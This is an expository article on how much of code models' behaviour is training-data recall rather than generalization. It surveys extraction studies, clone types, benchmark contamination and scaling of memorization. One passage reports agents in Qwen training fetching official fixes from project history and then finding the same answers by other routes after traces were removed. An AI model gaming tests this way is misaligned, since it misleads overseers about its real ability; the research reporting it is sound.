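# How Much of a Code Model's Behavior Is Recall Rather Than Generalization

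## What recall and generalization mean in a code model

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Given a description of a task or the first lines of a file, it returns code that often runs correctly. Developers train these models on public code, which already contains much of what people later ask for. A correct program may therefore come from recall, in which the model reproduces code, or the logic of code, that it stored during training. Storing it is called memorization. A correct program may also come from generalization, in which the model applies patterns learned from other code to produce code it never stored.

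The difference between recall and generalization matters to anyone who uses a test score to measure skill, because a model that passes by recall can fail on problems it hasn't seen. It also matters to code owners, because a model that recalls their code can reveal their private logic to strangers.

### How developers train a code model

Training starts with text cut into tokens, short pieces such as `return`, a bracket or part of a variable name. The model receives the beginning of a file and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this process through the whole collection of training text.

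Code models are trained on huge collections of code. For Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, Chen, Tworek and colleagues gathered Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). The Stack v2, a widely used open dataset, holds about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists its sources as an archive of public source code, documentation, notebooks, issues (bug reports and feature requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The training data therefore contain bug reports together with the changes that fixed them.

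The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the further training of an open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, including next-token training on GitHub data up to September 30, 2025. The team turned pull requests into exercises, each with a problem description, the code before the change and the edit that solved the problem. It removed exercises that overlapped with its benchmarks. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, models wrote code, software tested it, and training strengthened whatever had led to a pass.

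Next-token training does not distinguish storing from generalizing. Prediction error falls both when a model memorizes the exact text of a common software license and when it learns the rule that an open bracket needs a closing one. A correct answer looks the same either way. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) make this point about factual answers in general in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, and concede that nobody has yet drawn a clear line between memorization and generalization.

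### Verbatim, near-verbatim and functional recall

Suppose that a lending library's software contains this (invented) function, and that the file ended up in a model's training data:

```python
def late_fee(plan, days):
    if days <= 5:
        return 0
    if plan == "student":
        return 2
    if plan == "family":
        return 7
    return 12
```

Under the rule, readers get five days of grace, after which students pay 2, families 7 and everyone else 12. These numbers are arbitrary, so even a skilled programmer couldn't infer them from the function's name.

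Software engineers have a vocabulary for copies of such a function, because programmers copy code all the time. They call similar pieces of code clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, restate the usual four types:

- Type 1 (identical): the same code, apart from spacing, layout and comments.
- Type 2 (renamed): the same structure with other names or other literal values, such as `member` for `plan`.
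- Type 3 (modified): someone has added, changed or removed statements, say by inserting a line that logs each fee.
- Type 4 (same behavior in different code): a lookup table, for example, in place of the chain of `if` statements.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point out that the border between Types 3 and 4 is unclear because common definitions of Type 3 don't limit how many statements may change.

Verbatim recall is output that matches training code token for token. Near-verbatim recall allows differences, up to a limit set by some measure of textual similarity. One common measure, BLEU, scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the runs of one to four words they share. Researchers often set the threshold at 0.75, a value that, according to *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), came from inspecting examples by eye. Another measure is the number of token insertions,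 deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares a limit of five such edits with the BLEU threshold and finds that the two mostly agree. When they disagree, it is usually because one measure has missed a real near-copy.

Functional recall is output that reproduces the behavior of a training function in different text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measure it by running the training function $x$ and the model's version $x^*$ on the same $N$ inputs $I_1, \dots, I_N$ and counting how often everything observable comes out the same, including return values, errors and changes to files:

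$$\mathrm{SIM}_{\mathrm{func}}(x, x^*) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{Exec}(x, I_k) = \mathrm{Exec}(x^*, I_k)\right]$$

The test requires a match on at least 80% of inputs, a BLEU score below 0.75, and a comparison model that did not train on the function and fails to reach the same 80%. Because the test only samples behavior, it cannot prove that two functions are equivalent. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same thing.

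Now give a model the first line of the library's function and let it write the rest. One possible completion is an exact copy. A second uses a lookup table:

```python
    fees = {"student": 2, "family": 7}
    return fees.get(plan, 12) if days > 5 else 0
```

A third keeps the original's layout but has two different numbers:

```python
    if days <= 30:
        return 0
    if plan == "student":
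        return 2
    if plan == "family":
        return 7
    return 25
```

We can compare the versions by counting every name, number and symbol as one word when computing BLEU, and by running each version for a student, a family and a business that are 5, 10 and 40 days late.

| Completion | BLEU against the original body | Same fee as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 9 of 9 inputs |
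| Lookup table | 0 | 9 of 9 inputs |
| Changed numbers | 0.83 | 5 of 9 inputs |

A text comparison flags the exact copy and the version with changed numbers, but it misses the lookup table, which reproduces the library's entire rule. An execution test flags the copy and the lookup table but misses the version with changed numbers. That version is a Type 2 clone, since only literal values differ, but it charges a business nothing at ten days where the original charges 12. Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between text and behavior in Codex's output, where wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores against the reference solution than correct ones. This is one reason code benchmarks run tests.

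The clone types do not correspond exactly to the kinds of recall, either. Renaming both variables throughout the library's function would alone lower the BLEU score of its body to 0.67, so a Type 2 clone of such a short function can count as functional recall.

Meeus and colleagues found real cases much like the lookup table in 0.3 to 3.4% of the functions they tested. One training function contained hard-coded values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B, a model with openly available training data, was given little more than the function's signature. It wrote a restructured version, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, that matched the original on 80% of inputs, while the comparison model's version matched on none.

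### Why a match needs a comparison model

A code model can reproduce plenty of code without having seen the particular file it appears in. Almost any model will complete a function called `is_even` correctly, and probably with the same code thousands of programmers have written. The same is true of license headers and routine setup code. A match with a training file therefore shows memorization of that file only if a model trained without it would have failed to produce the same code.

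*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tests how often a model can complete a sequence exactly without having that sequence in its training data. The researchers trained language models and collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could complete exactly from the first. Then they deleted those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. With a stricter filter that also removed partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the sequences that could still be completed had near-copies or fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on a small open model, many of the memorized sequences are software licenses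 and other boilerplate.

Counterfactual memorization builds the comparison into the definition. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example $x$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\, x \in S}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\, x \notin S}\left[M(A(S), x)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the full dataset, $S$ is a random subset of it, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ measures how well that model does on $x$. For $M$, Zhang and colleagues use the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. The first term is the average performance of models trained on $x$, and the second is the average for models that were not. If models with the library's file in their training data predicted 95% of its tokens correctly, and models without it 70%, the score would be 0.25. For a license header,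 the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which would give a score of 0.01.

To estimate the score, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. Stock-market articles written from a template, which differed mainly in company names and figures, scored about 0.04, while an unusual press notice in capital letters scored 0.65.

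A low score can have more than one cause. Very hard texts score low because even the models that saw them failed to learn them. More important for code, a snippet that appears in a thousand repositories scores low because deleting one copy changes almost nothing, even though the model may well have stored it word for word. Because the formula measures dependence on a single example, it understates how much widely copied code a model has stored.

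Nobody can train hundreds of large models for such a comparison, so researchers make do with a single reference model that did not train on the example in question. Meeus and colleagues mostly used an earlier snapshot of the model under test. This is less precise, as they acknowledge, because the later snapshot has also trained on a lot of other code, and some of what looks like memorization could be improved programming ability.

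### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Extraction means prompting a model to see whether it returns stored training text, and the result depends on the prompt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a training string extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. They call a string $x$ discoverable if the model produces it when prompted with $p$, the text that precedes it in the training data, so that the model's output $\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$.

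To test whether the library's late-fee function is discoverable, a tester can paste in the top of the original file and check whether the model produces the rest. The function is extractable if someone without the file can get the original back just by asking for a late-fee function.

A discoverability test requires the training data, which many companies keep secret. It can also miss memorized strings, because the standard version takes one output per prompt, while models in everyday use choose tokens partly at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore proposes estimating the chance that a string appears over many attempts. Hartmann and colleagues caution more generally that every such test gives only a lower bound on what the weights hold, because a better extraction method may exist.

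### Benchmarks, and how SWE-bench grades a fix

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed method of grading. It is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in a model's training data. To avoid contamination, Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems of their benchmark, HumanEval, by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to many existing problems. For example, more than ten public repositories contained answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

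Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes all its tests. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. For a single attempt, pass@1, the expression reduces to $c/n$: 50 passes in 200 attempts give 25%. Nothing in the number depends on where the passing code came from.

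Testing a model on problems whose answers were first published after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, reduces the chance of recall. Those answers cannot be in the model's weights, though older code with the same logic can be.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, typically about 3,000 files. It must edit the code to resolve the issue. The human fix,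 known as the gold patch, edits 33 lines on average.

Grading uses two groups of tests that the model does not see. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model's edit broke anything else. A solution counts only if it passes both groups, but it does not have to resemble the human fix.

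Some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench were unfair. One task concerned a setting that scikit-learn accepted but ignored, and its test required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had chosen while discussing their own fix. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible to solve from the issue text, so a model that passes it without outside help has very probably memorized the wording. To remove such tasks, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a selection of 500. OpenAI warned at the time that the training data of models trained on internet text probably included these tasks, and it stopped using the benchmark in 2026.

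### Lookup, leaks and mixed answers

Recall draws on the weights, but a model can also find an existing answer during a test. Coding benchmarks now usually run models as agents, which can execute commands, read files and try again. The Qwen Team saw agents in training retrieve the official fix from a project's version history. After the team removed the obvious traces, more capable agents found the same information in other ways, including downloads from GitHub, until the team blocked commands that combined a repository link with a download tool.

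The prompt can also leak the answer. If the person who reported a bug pasted the corrected line into the report, the model only has to copy it. Removing network access and the project's later history prevents lookup, and editing the prompt prevents leaks, but neither prevents recall.

A single answer usually mixes recall and generalization. For example, a model might fix a text-processing bug with a call to `re.sub`, Python's function for replacing text that matches a pattern. The model must have stored the function's interface, because the order of the arguments is a convention that can't be deduced. But it may have worked out on the spot which pattern the bug calls for and where the call belongs in the program. The lookup table for library fees also puts stored numbers inside newly composed code. Similarly, a passing fix on SWE-bench can combine stored knowledge of how the project arranges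 its files with an edit that exists nowhere in the training data.

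## How much training code can be extracted from models

Extraction, the most direct way to test for recall, involves giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it writes the rest. Published extraction rates for code range from more than half of the passages tried to about one in eleven thousand suggestions. The models differ, but most of the variation comes from what each study tested and what it counted as a success.

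### An extraction test, step by step

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, tested a range of early code models as follows:

1. They collected Python files that had at least five duplicates on GitHub and cut stretches of 150 tokens from random places in them.
2. They gave the first 100 tokens of each stretch to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a Python model with 2.8 billion parameters (weights), and kept only the passages whose last 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. From these they picked 1,000 at random.
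3. They prompted each model under test with just the middle 50 tokens.
4. Each model continued by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same output.
5. They compared the output with the true last 50 tokens and counted exact matches.

Extraction studies usually use a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Fifty tokens of code is roughly five lines.

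The largest model, CodeGen-16B-Mono, reproduced 47.1% of the passages. Every passage came from a widely copied file, and a smaller model from the same family had already reproduced its ending. The 47% is therefore a success rate on passages chosen because they were easy to extract, not a rate for training code in general. If one duplicated passage in a hundred passed this screening, the larger model would have reproduced about half a percent of all the duplicated passages, plus any that it had memorized and the smaller model had not.

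Even on this selected set, results varied widely. The screening model had completed all 1,000 passages when prompted with 100 tokens, but completed only 30.3% when prompted with 50. CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter Python model, completed 31.4%, while InCoder, a model of similar size from Facebook, completed 11.5%. Some developers had not published their training data, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues could not check whether every model had seen every passage.

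These models date from 2021 to 2023, and their scores are now history. The design is still in use.

### Extraction before and after fine-tuning

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, dropped the step of using a model to screen for easily extracted passages. They tested StarCoder2, a 2024 model family with open training data, on 1,000 Java passages picked at random from those with more than three duplicates in that data. Given 250 tokens of context, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 54.9% of cases. Even without this screening, the passages were far from typical, because models memorize repeated code much more readily than code that appears only once in their training data.

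Salerno and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test. The rate fell by more than half, to 23.5%, but the model still retained some of the passages it failed to return. With a 100-token prompt, it returned 15.5% of the tested passages, and lengthening the prompt recovered another 8 percentage points. Fine-tuning had changed which continuation the model ranked first, and greedy decoding shows only that continuation.

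Salerno and colleagues also tried to extract the new fine-tuning files, testing the model both before and after it had trained on them. Among passages with more than three copies in the fine-tuning set, the original model already completed 30.0%, and the model completed 60.9% after three rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore raised the rate by 30.9 percentage points, about half of what the final figure alone would suggest.

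The model could complete some files it had supposedly never seen, from a collection built to exclude near-copies of StarCoder2's training data. Salerno and colleagues suspect that some copies slipped through anyway, and that Java is repetitive enough for a model to predict some passages without having stored them. For passages that occurred only once in the fine-tuning set, the completion rate rose from a baseline of about 2% to 7.5% after fine-tuning.

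Ordinary prose has a much lower baseline. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the open model OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Over 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the first group exactly but only one passage from the second, and that passage turned out to be in the training data. Over 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the first group. Cooper and colleagues used the second group to calculate a false-positive rate of 1.84% at that length, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorization for an encyclopedia entry, but much weaker evidence for Java boilerplate unless the tester also has a baseline.

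### What a model writes without a prompt

In *What Do Code Models Memorize?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023) prompted CodeParrot with only the start-of-text marker and generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each. They then used a clone detector, a program that finds copied code, to search for runs of at least six lines that were identical in the outputs and the model's 50 gigabytes of training files.

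CodeParrot's outputs contained 40,125 different snippets of training code, the longest of which was 53 lines. About 57% of the outputs contained at least one. CodeParrot solved only 3.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, so a model can return long stretches of working code while having little ability to write its own.

The count of 40,125 is a poor measure of how much training data the model had stored, because it depends on how many outputs are sampled. When Yang and colleagues extended their sample to 10 million outputs, they collected more than 8 million different snippets, though each new batch added fewer than the last. They also had no comparison model, so even six lines of standard imports count as memorized.

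Yang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 381 snippets by content, allowing more than one label per snippet. License and copyright notices appeared in 216, import statements in 129, function definitions in 39, conditional statements in 14 and tests in 4. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that starts from an empty prompt, since licenses and imports come at the top of a file. When they prompted the model with function headers from files outside the training data, a new sample of 381 contained more program logic. Snippets with conditional statements rose from 14 to 33, and those with error handling rose from 9 to 32.

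Some of the recalled material was private. The 20,000 outputs contained 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that also appeared in the training data.

### Which kinds of code come back

The Yang sample shows what a model tends to write unprompted. Finding out which kinds of code a model stores most readily also requires knowing how many passages of each kind the researchers tried, which the other two studies report. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, with 50-token prompts for CodeGen and 100-token prompts for StarCoder2.

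| Kind of passage | CodeGen-16B-Mono, Python | StarCoder2-15B, Java | StarCoder2-15B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other data tables | 69% (93 of 135) | 81% (133 of 164) | 29% |
| Licenses | 54% (7 of 13) | 76% (94 of 124) | 12% |
| Documentation | 44% (38 of 86) | 30% (52 of 173) | 9% |
| Ordinary program logic | 44% (296 of 679) | 35% (136 of 388) | 16% |
| Tests | 43% (37 of 87) | 8% (4 of 50) | 8% |

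In both languages, models reproduce data tables more often than any other kind of code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these tables are so dense with information that a model has to memorize them because it can't produce them by generalizing. A correctly reproduced data table is therefore better evidence of recall than a correctly reproduced loop. The gap between data tables and ordinary logic is widest in small models. CodeGen's 350-million-parameter version reproduced 38% of the data tables but only 6% of the ordinary logic.

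Models often reproduce licenses because so many files contain the same ones, though Salerno and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced recall of licenses the most. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) also reports extracting material other than boilerplate, including documentation, data structures and code that was unique in the training data.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models memorize code less than ordinary text, the opposite of what they expected. They compared their code benchmark with an existing text benchmark whose organizers had screened passages in much the same way, using GPT-Neo 1.3B. Given 50 tokens, GPT-Neo completed 45.6% of the text passages it had helped to select, while CodeGen-2B-Mono completed 30.3% of the code passages it had helped to select. Pythia-6.9B, the best text model in the main comparison, completed 72.8% of the text passages, while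 a code model more than twice its size completed 47.1% of the code passages.

The scoring may explain part of this difference. The text benchmark included only passages whose prompt had a single continuation in the training data. The code benchmark did not guarantee this, and a few lines of code can easily recur in several files that then continue differently. If a model returned the continuation from one file but the tester had taken the passage from another, it would be scored as a miss. The result gives some reason to doubt that code is especially prone to verbatim recall, but it is too weak to establish that text is more prone to it.

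### Recitation in ordinary use

In all of these tests, researchers were trying to extract training data, which developers using a coding assistant usually aren't. The best study of ordinary use is still an early one, GitHub (2021), which examined the company's assistant Copilot during an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. Copilot then ran on OpenAI's Codex. The data covered 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 user weeks (a user week is one week in which one person used Copilot for Python).

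An automatic filter first selected suggestions that overlapped with training code for at least 60 "words", counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word. That is about six lines of code, at an average of about ten words per line. The overlap could include code the user had already typed. This left 473 suggestions.

A GitHub engineer then reviewed the cases and removed near-repeats, which left 185. Of these, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way to do a common task. The engineer classed the remaining 41 as recitations. That is about one per 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool.

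The engineer had to judge which cases were the "obvious way to do a common task" and set them aside. This judgment was a rough human version of a reference model, since the engineer was asking whether a programmer who had never seen the source would have written the same code. GitHub published the cases so that others could sort them differently.

All 41 recitations matched code that appeared in at least ten files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred. They also clustered in nearly empty files, where Copilot had little context. In one case it began a blank file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. GitHub later made Copilot wait until a file had some content before suggesting anything.

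GitHub (2023) later gave a looser figure when it introduced a feature that shows developers the public code matching a suggestion. It said that less than one percent of suggestions had matches, and that these were unevenly spread across uses. GitHub's current documentation, *code referencing*, gives the same figure. This is not evidence that recitation has increased since 2021. The newer check compares a suggestion and its surroundings, about 150 characters according to ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*, with all public code on GitHub. A few common lines are enough for a match, and nobody removes trivial matches from the count. GitHub appears to be the only large provider that has published such a rate.

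An outside test of ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared Java methods written by ChatGPT with a collection of copyleft code, whose licenses require anyone distributing a derived program to share it on the same terms. It found no measurable similarity for 82.67% of the ChatGPT methods. Similarity rose in several cases when the prompt included more context, such as a whole class instead of a comment.

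That seems to contradict GitHub's finding that Copilot recites when it lacks context. The likely explanation is that extraction prompts take their context from an existing file, which leads the model toward the stored text. A developer's own half-written program provides new context, which probably leads the model away from that text.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the main results. It includes the near-verbatim rates from Meeus and colleagues, who tested functions of 10 to 50 lines in four open models and subtracted what a reference model could already do.

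| Study and model | What counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CodeParrot | Output with six or more lines identical to training code | 20,000 outputs from an empty start | about 57% |
| Salerno and colleagues, StarCoder2-15B | Exact 50-token continuation | 1,000 Java passages with more than three duplicates | 54.9% |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues, CodeGen-16B-Mono | Exact 50-token continuation | 1,000 Python passages that a smaller model had already completed | 47.1% |
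| Meeus and colleagues, four open models | Near-verbatim function that the reference model failed to produce | Functions with meaningful logic, up to 5,000 per dataset | 0.3–1.0% |
| GitHub, Copilot in 2021 | Recitation confirmed by a person | 453,780 suggestions | 0.009% |

The studies differ most in how the researchers chose their samples. Salerno and colleagues took duplicated passages, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues took duplicated passages that a model had already returned. Meeus and colleagues sampled functions at random and kept those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. This filter removes much of the boilerplate that inflates the other rates.

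Researchers can also select likely memorized code after a model has generated it. Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs each from InCoder and another model, StarCoder, ranked them by a score meant to pick out memorized code, and searched GitHub for the top 100 from each. They found matching code for 81% of InCoder's top outputs and 75% of StarCoder's. Because the outputs were selected this way, these percentages don't estimate how often matches occur across all 20,000.

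Extraction estimates should also subtract a baseline. On one set of Python functions, OLMo-3-32B produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6%, but the reference model did so for 1.2%. The functions that only OLMo-3-32B reproduced made up just 0.5% of the set.

The prompt explains much of the gap between CodeParrot and Copilot. Both studies used a threshold of about six lines, so CodeParrot's 57% should be compared with the 473 Copilot suggestions that passed the automatic filter, or 0.1%. CodeParrot generated up to 512 tokens from an empty prompt, while Copilot was usually continuing someone's unfinished work, often with much shorter pieces of code. The models and their training data also differed, so the prompt can't explain all of the gap.

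Recitations can be frequent across a company even when the rate per suggestion is low. At one recitation per ten user weeks, a company with a hundred Python developers would get about ten a week.

Meeus and colleagues did not pick functions for being duplicated or easy to extract, so their figures are the best guide in the table to how much typical training code a model can recite. The figures suggest that training a model on a particular nontrivial function leads it to recite that function nearly word for word in at most about one case in a hundred. This estimate excludes widely copied code that the reference model had also learned.

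### What a text match misses

Every rate in the table depends on matching text, so a model that returned the library's fee rule as a lookup table would count as a failure in all five studies. Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that Meeus and colleagues flagged by running the code.

Models can memorize text that greedy decoding doesn't reveal. For every 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce it from the preceding 50 tokens. As a baseline they used a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff, and counted a stretch as memorized if its probability exceeded that of every stretch of original prose in the newer book. By this measure the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel lay in stretches that someone could expect to see word for word within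 100,000 attempts. A famous novel is an extreme case, and nobody has published the same calculation for a code repository.

Copilot can block suggestions that match public code, which lowers the rate of recall that users see without changing the model's weights. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that such a filter is fairly easy to get around.

### Tracing generated code to its source

Extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a known file. Provenance tracking starts from the model's output instead and checks whether it came from existing code, which is what a developer who has just accepted a suggestion wants to know.

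Training sets contain billions of snippets, which makes them hard to search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) splits the search into two stages. First, a small model converts the code fragment into a list of numbers, and a database returns the 100 snippets with the most similar lists. The second stage ranks those 100 by comparing their fingerprints with the fragment's. To make a fingerprint, it strips out comments and spacing, cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, converts each piece into a number and keeps a selection of the numbers. Renaming a variable changes only the numbers for pieces that include part of its name, so the rest still match.

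The system was tested on fragments cut from a pool of 100,000 snippets, with some names replaced in half of the tests. Each fragment scored 1 if its true source ranked first, one half if it ranked second, and so on. The average score was 0.90 for 60-token fragments but 0.11 for 7-token fragments, which are too short to identify a single source file. OLMoTrace, an existing tool that searches for exact matches, averaged 0.44 on 60-token fragments with replaced names, because each replaced name splits the matching text.

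These fragments came from real files, so the test shows that the system can find a known source, but not how often models copy. Gurioli and colleagues state that a similar snippet doesn't prove memorization. They also left out code with changed statements or a different structure, because such a fragment may be a reworking of one source or a generalization over many, in which case there is no single source to credit.

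Every extraction test needs the training data, which the developers of the strongest current models keep private. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a substitute, a tool that searches the web for code resembling a model's output and looks up its license. The tool is useful to developers worried about copyright, but it provides weak evidence of recall. A match doesn't show that the model trained on that page, and a search may find no match simply because the source has gone offline or was never public.

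## How recall changes with duplication, model size and prompt length

StarCoder2 and CodeGen reproduced about half of the passages in their extraction tests, and those passages all came from files with several copies in public code. The number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt all strongly affect recall.

### How much public code is duplicated

*Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023) summarizes a 2017 study that counted files in GitHub projects written in four languages. The study excluded forks, which are copies of whole projects that users make through GitHub.

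| Language | Files | Share left after removing exact copies | Share left when files over 80% similar also count as copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 60% | 30% |
| C++ | 61.6 million | 27% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 29% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 6% | 3% |

JavaScript is an extreme case because its package manager downloads a copy of every library a project uses into a folder called `node_modules`. Only a small share of projects had uploaded this folder to GitHub, but it accounted for 70% of the JavaScript files. Without it, 89% of the files were still duplicates.

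Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) reported a larger count in *The Stack*, which describes the predecessor of The Stack v2. They downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories containing 51.8 billion files, of which only 5.3 billion were distinct. Of the distinct files with permissive licenses, which let others reuse code with few conditions, 38.6% were near-copies of others.

Duplicates can make a model look better than it is, because a random split of a dataset puts copies of the same file into both the training set and the test set. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) examined ten research datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. Duplicates still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files.

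Allamanis then trained a small neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript files. It was right 55.1% of the time when the test set included files with copies in the training data, and 49.1% when it did not. For names of variables and functions, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. Names are partly arbitrary, so a model that can't recall them often has little basis for predicting them. Larger networks also gained more from having seen the copies.

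### Three log-linear relationships

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the standard measurements of recall in language models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, source code and other text. For each of ten sequence lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens, they picked about 50,000 sequences from the training data, with equal numbers from each range of duplicate counts. They prompted the models with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and counted how often the models reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

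- **Model size:** ten times as many parameters raised the share of sequences completed by 19 percentage points.
- **Copies:** the share rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 to 900. Models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies.
- **Prompt length:** the largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

These relationships are log-linear, meaning that multiplying the cause by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the effect. For a model with $N$ parameters, the recall rate $r$ in percentage points is roughly

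$$r(N) \approx r(N_0) + 19 \log_{10}(N/N_0)$$

where $N_0$ is the size of some smaller model in the same family. Doubling the parameters therefore adds about 5.7 points. The relationship can't continue indefinitely, since no model can complete more than 100% of the sequences.

A longer prompt helps a tester find code the model has memorized, but unlike duplication and model size, it has no effect on what the weights contain.

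Better text prediction, which could let a larger model complete more sequences without having stored more of them, explains little of GPT-Neo's increase. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a family of similar size trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and GPT-2's rate barely rose as the models got larger. Most of what it completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

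This control is less convincing for code. GPT-2 trained on web pages, while GPT-Neo also trained on a large amount of source code. A larger GPT-Neo may be better at predicting code in general, and the GPT-2 comparison would not detect that.

One example shows the difference between plausible code and stored code. The prompt ended partway through a Linux kernel function that registers a cryptographic template. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the original, which takes a lock and then loops over the list of templates. The two smaller models wrote code that looks like kernel code but doesn't match the original. The 2.7-billion-parameter model left out the lock and looped over a different list, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model began allocating memory.

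The 40% figure is a poor guide to recall of typical training text because the sample contained so many duplicates. Carlini and colleagues also drew sequences uniformly at random from the training data. With 950-token prompts, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of these sequences, the smallest completed 4%, and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2%. The largest GPT-Neo model is 48 times the size of the smallest, but its raw completion rate was less than twice as high.

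The scoring also undercounted recall. For sequences with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% followed the same prompt somewhere in the training data. The same undercounting may have lowered the scores for code in the comparison by Al-Kaswan and colleagues.

### Size effects in newer models

GPT-Neo is an old and small family, but recall also increases with model size in newer ones. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested six families with open training data, including models of up to 32 billion parameters, in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They gave each model 32 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Within each family, recall rose roughly with the logarithm of model size.

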